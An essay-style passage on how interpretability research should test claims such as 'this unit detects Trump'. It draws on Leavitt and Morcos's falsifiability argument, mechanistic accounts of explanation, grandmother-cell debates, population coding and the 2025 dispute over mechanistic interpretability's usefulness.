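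## The argument over what counts as an explanation, 2017 to 2026

In 2026, Knauer and Rodner reported selective units without testing what the network did with them, as many researchers had done before. Leavitt and Morcos had already argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that work of this kind can produce "illusory progress". They accepted intuition as a source of ideas, but objected that researchers often treated an intuitive result as a conclusion and didn't look for evidence against it.

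They used the bell curve to show how intuition can fail in a large network. A single number drawn from a standard bell curve will probably be close to zero. Drawing 2,560 numbers, one for each unit in the layer that contains CLIP's Trump unit, gives a point in a 2,560-dimensional space. The square of the point's distance from the centre is the sum of the 2,560 squared numbers, which average about 1, so the distance is about √2,560, or 51, and almost always between 48 and 53. Although each number is most likely to be near zero, such points form a thin shell, like a soap bubble, with practically none near the centre.

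### Three assumptions about a striking picture

Leavitt and Morcos's clearest example of illusory progress is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer. In a photograph of a cat, it might highlight the ears. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced all of a network's weights with random ones and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, often produced similar maps. People also pay attention to edges, so the maps could look right even if they didn't depend on the network.

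Pictures of what excites a single unit can mislead in a similar way. Leavitt and Morcos think they encourage three assumptions:

- The picture represents how the unit behaves. But suppose a unit's activation is higher the more probable an image is as random static. Each pixel's most likely value is the average one, so the image that excites the unit most is plain grey, which real static practically never looks like.
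- The unit is responsible for a clearly defined part of the task. But when Zhou and colleagues removed a bed unit, accuracy fell more on youth hostels than on bedrooms.
- The unit is representative of the network. But CLIP can recognise many people, and Trump was the only one for whom Goh and colleagues found a unit in every version they examined.

Leavitt and Morcos recommend measuring effects, comparing them with a baseline, and checking whether an explanation helps people predict what the network will do. They also want researchers to be most suspicious of the most intuitive results. Some researchers were already doing much of this. Leavitt and Morcos list *Zoom In* among the works that rely only on pictures or qualitative description. That is too harsh, because Olah's group had also removed a unit and checked which animals the network then misclassified.

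### Turning "this unit detects Trump" into a testable claim

Leavitt and Morcos rewrote a vague claim about selective units three times to show the kind of claim they wanted instead. A claim about the Trump unit can be rewritten in the same steps.

| Strength | Leavitt and Morcos's example | A version for the Trump unit |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective units are the foundation of how networks work | CLIP's concept of Trump is in this unit |
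| Weak | If selectivity matters, we should find selective units | If CLIP represents Trump, we should find a unit that responds to him |
| Average | Removing selective units should lower accuracy | Silencing the unit should make CLIP worse at recognising Trump |
| Strong | Removing a curve unit should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to its selectivity | Silencing the unit should harm recognition of Trump more than of other people, and more than silencing similar units does |

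The very weak claim can't be wrong, because nobody has specified what result would count against it. The weak claim can be tested, but confirming it would reveal little, since someone who searches 2,560 units for one that responds to any famous person will probably find something. The average claim is about cause and effect, but silencing a unit might make CLIP slightly worse at recognising everybody rather than just one person.

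To support the strong claim, researchers would need to run something like the following experiment. They would show CLIP 1,000 new photographs of Trump and 1,000 of each of 20 other politicians, and have it choose among the 21 names. They would then repeat the test with the Trump unit silenced, and again with each of 100 comparison units silenced in turn, chosen because they are about as active as the Trump unit on the same photographs.

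The hypothesis is that CLIP relies on this unit to recognise Trump in particular. The null hypothesis is that silencing it lowers accuracy on Trump no more than silencing a typical comparison unit does. Suppose CLIP normally names Trump correctly 95% of the time, and 93 to 96% of the time with a comparison unit silenced. If accuracy is 94% without the Trump unit, the hypothesis has failed, even if many pictures of Trump excite the unit. If accuracy falls to 60% and accuracy on the other politicians doesn't change, the hypothesis has passed a serious test. If accuracy on Pence and Bannon falls as much as accuracy on Trump, the unit is better described as representing a topic, as Goh and colleagues suspected.

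Bocini's thesis doesn't tell us which of these would happen, because he did not test how well CLIP matched the pictures with Trump's name.

Leavitt and Morcos also wanted a rival hypothesis, that the network relies more on a mixture of units than on any single one. Researchers can test this by removing a direction from the list of activations x:

x′ = x − (x · d)d

Here d is a direction of length 1, and x · d measures how far the activations extend in that direction. If two units have activations of (4, 3) and d is (0.6, 0.8), then x · d is 4.8 and the new activations are (1.12, −0.84), whose component along d is zero. If d is (1, 0), the formula sets the first unit to zero, so silencing one unit is a special case of removing a direction.

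For Trump, the direction d could be the average activations for his photographs minus the average for photographs of other politicians, scaled to length 1. If removing d did more damage than silencing the Trump unit, Leavitt and Morcos would conclude that CLIP relies more on the mixture of units than on the single unit. But this comparison favours the mixture, because the researcher has fitted its 2,560 numbers to pictures of Trump, and the number for the Trump unit is probably among the largest. A fairer test would build the direction from the other 2,559 units and check whether removing it does as much damage as silencing the Trump unit.

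Leavitt and Morcos say their two experiments separate what is necessary from what is sufficient, but that seems wrong, because both experiments remove something. To learn whether the unit is enough to make CLIP choose Trump's name, someone would have to activate it on pictures of other people.

### Parts, activities and organisation

If the Trump unit passed all these tests, we would know that CLIP depends on it, but we still wouldn't know how CLIP recognises Trump. Many philosophers of science think that an explanation in biology has to describe how something happens by giving its mechanism. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". On this account, to explain something is to describe how the activities and arrangement of the parts produce it from beginning to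 end.

One of their examples is how a nerve cell passes on a signal. The cell releases molecules, which drift across a narrow gap, attach to receptors on the next cell and change its electrical state. Each step produces the next, and the arrangement matters because the molecules would not arrive if the cells were far apart. If we draw a mechanism as A → B → C and can't say what happens at one of the arrows, the explanation has a gap.

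Naming a part doesn't fill such a gap. Machamer and colleagues point out that what penicillin does, rather than penicillin as such, cures pneumonia. We have identified the Trump unit and know what excites it, but we can't describe the steps that lead from a photograph to the unit or from the unit to the choice of a caption. We are closer to explaining the car unit in Inception V1, because Olah and colleagues identified the window and wheel units that excite it and showed why their arrangement matters.

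Carl Craver later proposed a way to decide which parts belong in a mechanism, which he called mutual manipulability. A part belongs if changing what it does changes what the whole does, and changing what the whole does also changes what the part does. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, illustrate this with a tiny worm that backs up when something taps its head. Researchers can test whether a certain neuron is part of the mechanism in three ways:

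- They can remove the neuron, tap the worm's head and see whether it still backs up.
- They can stimulate the neuron without a tap and see whether the worm backs up.
- They can tap the worm's head and record whether the neuron fires as it backs up.

Neither recording a unit's activity nor removing the unit is enough on its own. Suppose a unit in CLIP outputs 5 for every picture and keeps later sums at the right level. Removing it would stop CLIP from recognising Trump, but showing CLIP a picture of Trump would not change the unit's activity. Conversely, the light on Thomas and French's food machine changes with the food, but removing it has no effect.

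Craver considers the matter undecided when the evidence goes in only one direction. This is sensible because a part with a backup, such as one of two redundant bed units, can look just like the light.

Michael Baumgartner and other critics argued that mutual manipulability makes no sense, because the neuron's firing is part of the worm's reversal, so nobody can change the reversal first and let it cause a change in the firing. Craver and colleagues replied that experimenters don't do this. They change the starting conditions by tapping the worm's head, then observe both the neuron and the outcome. Together, the experiments show that the neuron is on the causal path from the tap to the reversal.

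In answering the critics, they added the requirement that the activity researchers produce artificially must match the activity seen when the process runs normally. This requirement matters for artificial networks. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes the neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, but that doesn't mean brushing can kill it.

The best-known experiment on the Golden Gate Bridge feature doesn't meet this requirement, because Templeton and colleagues turned the feature up far beyond its normal range. A better experiment would raise the feature only to a level that sentences about the bridge produce, and would also remove it while the model answers questions about the bridge.

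The 2005 recordings provide even less of an explanation. They identified cells that might be part of a memory mechanism, but the researchers did not measure whether the patients formed any memories. Ison's experiment came closer to an explanation because the cells' firing changed as patients learned to associate people with places.

Machamer and colleagues don't claim that every explanation describes a mechanism. A complete wiring diagram of CLIP's response to Trump wouldn't explain why a system should have a unit that responds to him, which is the kind of question Marr raised. Goh and colleagues could suggest, without tracing any connections, that CLIP has one because captions often mention Trump.

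### What a discovery can do without an explanation

A finding can be important without explaining anything, because a single well-documented case can refute a theory under which it should not exist. Defenders of the 2005 recordings can say that the recordings refuted the theory of fully distributed codes, in which each cell helps represent about half of everything.

This is a good argument, but the famous cell is only a small part of the evidence. A testing session typically included about 14 people or things. If a cell responds to half of everything, the chance that it responds to at most one of the 14 is 15 in 16,384, or about 0.1%. If it responds to 10% of everything, the chance is 58%. So one cell that responds only to Aniston is strong evidence against the most extreme distributed code, but hardly any evidence against a moderately distributed one. To rule out the moderately distributed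 code, Waydo and colleagues had to analyse 1,425 units, most of which responded to nothing they were tested on.

The refutation also applies only to the medial temporal lobe, where the researchers recorded. People who believed in distributed codes could accept it there and still point to the graded responses of face cells in the visual cortex.

Leavitt and Morcos partly agree with this defence. They think showing that something exists is usually a weak result, unless there was strong evidence against its existence. The value of a discovery then depends on what people had good reason to expect. By this standard, the Halle Berry cell was a bigger discovery than similar units in CLIP, because CLIP was trained to match pictures with words.

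Another defence is that young sciences have to describe things before they can explain them. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues compared their work with early microscopy. Robert Hooke published drawings of cork cells in 1665, but Theodor Schwann did not propose that animals, like plants, are made of cells until 1839. Olah and colleagues also argued that claims about small circuits are falsifiable, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights.

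The comparison with microscopy is fair up to a point, but we remember microscopy because it succeeded. Astronomers also spent decades carefully drawing canals on Mars, which turned out to be illusions. Other instruments confirmed what microscopists had drawn, but not the canals. Curve detectors have done well on this kind of check, because photographs, drawings and weights all led to the same description. Neuron 221 in BERT did badly, because its apparent meaning changed from one collection of sentences to the next.

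In *The Value of Failure in Science* (2019), the philosopher Ann-Sophie Barwich treats the grandmother cell as a failed idea, but argues that failures can be fruitful because they make scientists question their assumptions and their measures of success. The history of the idea offers some support for this. Gross's group thought of testing hands and faces partly because they knew about Konorski's gnostic units, and Google's researchers set out to see whether a network could develop a "grandmother neuron" for faces.

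But a mistaken idea also takes time away from other work. Researchers looking for grandmother cells choose celebrities and relatives as stimuli and report the most selective cells, and they may neglect cells that respond moderately to many things. We can't know what the field would have found with a different guiding idea, so it is hard to say whether the grandmother cell idea helped on balance.

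In a 2020 commentary on *The Value of Failure in Science*, Roy disputed that the grandmother cell idea had failed. His earlier article, *An extension of the localist representation theory*, cites Barlow as claiming that grandmother cells exist and can now be "studied reliably", although Barlow had proposed cardinal cells as an alternative to them in 1972. As in the dispute between Bowers and his critics, much of the disagreement comes from how people define a grandmother cell, and scientists can learn from an idea's failure only if they agree beforehand on what would count as failure.

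### Populations and training recipes

Leavitt and Morcos concluded that researchers should pay more attention to activity across many units. Neuroscientists have developed methods for this. In one family of these methods, described by He and colleagues, researchers study the geometry of a population's responses. Each response is a point, and the distances between points show which things the population responds to similarly.

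Suppose three units produce (5, 1, 0) for Aniston, (4, 2, 0) for Kudrow and (0, 1, 6) for the Eiffel Tower. The responses to the two actresses are √(1² + 1²), or 1.4, apart, while the responses to Aniston and the tower are 7.8 apart. Rotating the axes would change what every unit responds to but not these distances. Researchers can therefore use such distances to compare a brain with an artificial network without deciding which nerve cell corresponds to which artificial neuron.

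The population view also gives a reason for units to respond to combinations of things. Suppose one unit is active when Aniston is in a picture, another is active when Pitt is, and a later unit should fire when exactly one of them is there. The later unit can't do this if it only compares a weighted sum of their activations with a threshold. Each weight must exceed the threshold for the unit to fire for one person alone, and the threshold can't be negative, or the unit would fire when neither is there. But then the sum of the two weights also exceeds the threshold, so the unit fires when both are there.

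Adding a unit that is active only for the couple solves the problem:

score = Aniston + Pitt − 2 × couple

The score is 1 for either person alone and 0 for both or neither. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity, and He and colleagues note that it makes a population's responses more flexible. A unit that looks confusing by itself may therefore be useful.

A population of neurons can contain information that the brain or network does not use, so He and colleagues warn against drawing causal conclusions from geometry alone.

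In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording suggested looking for explanations in how networks learn. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. They argued that the code is far easier to understand than the trained network, and that the rules by which brains develop and learn may likewise be easier to understand than the responses of their cells.

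This approach is good at explaining why a network has certain units. Goh and colleagues gave this kind of explanation when they suggested that data from 2016 would have produced a Hillary Clinton unit, which someone could test by training a new CLIP. The approach is less useful for explaining a particular network. Goh and colleagues found that different versions of CLIP had units for different people, and no one could have worked out from the training code that dollar signs would make one version classify a photograph as a piggy bank.

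### Judging an explanation by its use

In 2025, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their behaviour, began to disagree more openly about the field's purpose. In the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and 27 colleagues (2025) define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal.

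"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" describes the work as three steps: divide the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the description. It criticizes researchers for often treating untested descriptions as conclusions. A good description should let people predict what will happen when they change a part, explain strange failures, or build a replacement. The most demanding test is to use the description to solve a real problem as well as other methods can.

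Some findings fare differently under this practical standard than under the mechanistic account. Goh and colleagues correctly predicted from a unit's responses that dollar signs could fool CLIP, although they had not traced how the unit worked. By the practical standard, this is only a modest success, because the "shark" attack worked better and was not based on any unit's responses.

A technique can also be useful without explaining how a model works. For example, asking a language model to write about a topic works better than turning up a feature for it. Conversely, a correct account of curve detectors explains a good deal even if nobody has a use for it.

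In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the field should receive fewer resources. They think networks are complex systems, like the weather, which scientists usually study at a higher level. Meteorologists, for example, don't track every molecule in the atmosphere. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could explain its behaviour in a paragraph or so. A short explanation would also leave out rare cases, where dangerous behaviour often occurs.

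They then review the field's record, including saliency maps and the illusion in BERT. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding units involved in one task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, but their explanation worked less well after a slight change in the task's format. In March 2025, Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because they were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts.

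The argument about rare cases is strong, since most of the evidence for named units also comes from their clearest responses. The argument about size is weaker, because an explanation doesn't have to cover everything a system does. The account of how windows and wheels excite a car unit takes a few sentences and is useful even though it doesn't explain anything about dogs. The comparison with other sciences also supports Hendrycks and Hiscott less clearly than they suggest. Biologists don't explain heredity with subatomic particles, but they do explain it with molecules, which are far smaller than an organism. The difficulty is finding the right level of explanation, which may differ from one ability to another.

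There are also cases in which the mechanistic approach has worked, at least on a small scale. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. A person might add them and subtract 12. The network instead used a method based on waves, which researchers understood only after studying it. The basic idea is to turn each number into an angle and combine the angles with

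cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b
sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

On a 12-hour clock, 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. The formulas give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 for their sum, which correspond to 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. This explains how the network gets its answer, and the explanation doesn't depend on finding "a neuron for 2". But clock arithmetic is much simpler than what a commercial language model does, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that methods developed on small networks may not work on larger ones.

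Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and changes them to control a model's behaviour. They report using it to make models more honest and harder to attack, so they have a stake in it. It may well be more useful for some purposes, but showing that a pattern affects a model's honesty doesn't explain how the model decides what to say. Hendrycks and Hiscott would answer that safety doesn't require knowing this.

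Sharkey and colleagues concede much of the criticism, including that interpretability has produced few tools that make leading systems safer and that researchers have often failed to compare their methods with simpler ones. Even a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features left out much of what GPT-4 was using. When researchers inserted it into the model, GPT-4's performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation.

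They reply that a method needn't beat every alternative straight away, because one that does about as well may improve with more research or be useful in combination with others. This is reasonable for a young method, but it needs a limit. Otherwise, no amount of disappointing results would count against the programme, and Leavitt and Morcos's complaint about single claims would apply to the whole field.

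### Five findings and four questions

The table applies the four questions behind "a neuron for X" to five of the best-known findings. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is spread across many neurons, and the other four findings concern single units.

| Finding | Does it respond to X? | Does it respond to little else? | Does the system use it for X? | Do we know how the response arises? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
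| Jennifer Aniston cell | Yes, to all seven photographs of her alone, but little or not at all to those with Brad Pitt | Within one session, yes; the patient saw only 87 pictures | Unknown; nobody silenced or stimulated it | No; nobody traced its inputs |
| Google's cat unit | To some extent; it was 10 points more accurate than always answering "no" | No; even its best threshold left many errors | Unknown; nobody removed it | No; the researchers did not trace its weights |
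| Curve detectors | Yes, in photographs and drawings, across many sizes and colours | Mostly when strongly active; weak responses are less clear | Probably; later shape detectors receive their signals | Largely; handwritten weights produce similar responses |
| Donald Trump unit | Yes, in photographs, cartoons and text, but nobody has measured how many pictures of him it misses | Mostly when strongly active; it responds more weakly to his associates | Partly tested; silencing it changes CLIP's output, but the effect on naming him is unknown | No; nobody traced how faces, hats and slogans excite it |
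| Golden Gate Bridge feature | Yes, in several languages and in pictures, but nobody has measured how many mentions it misses | Mostly when strongly active; weaker responses include other bridges | Partly tested; turning it far up changes the answers, but the model may not need it | No; nobody traced how earlier layers produce it |
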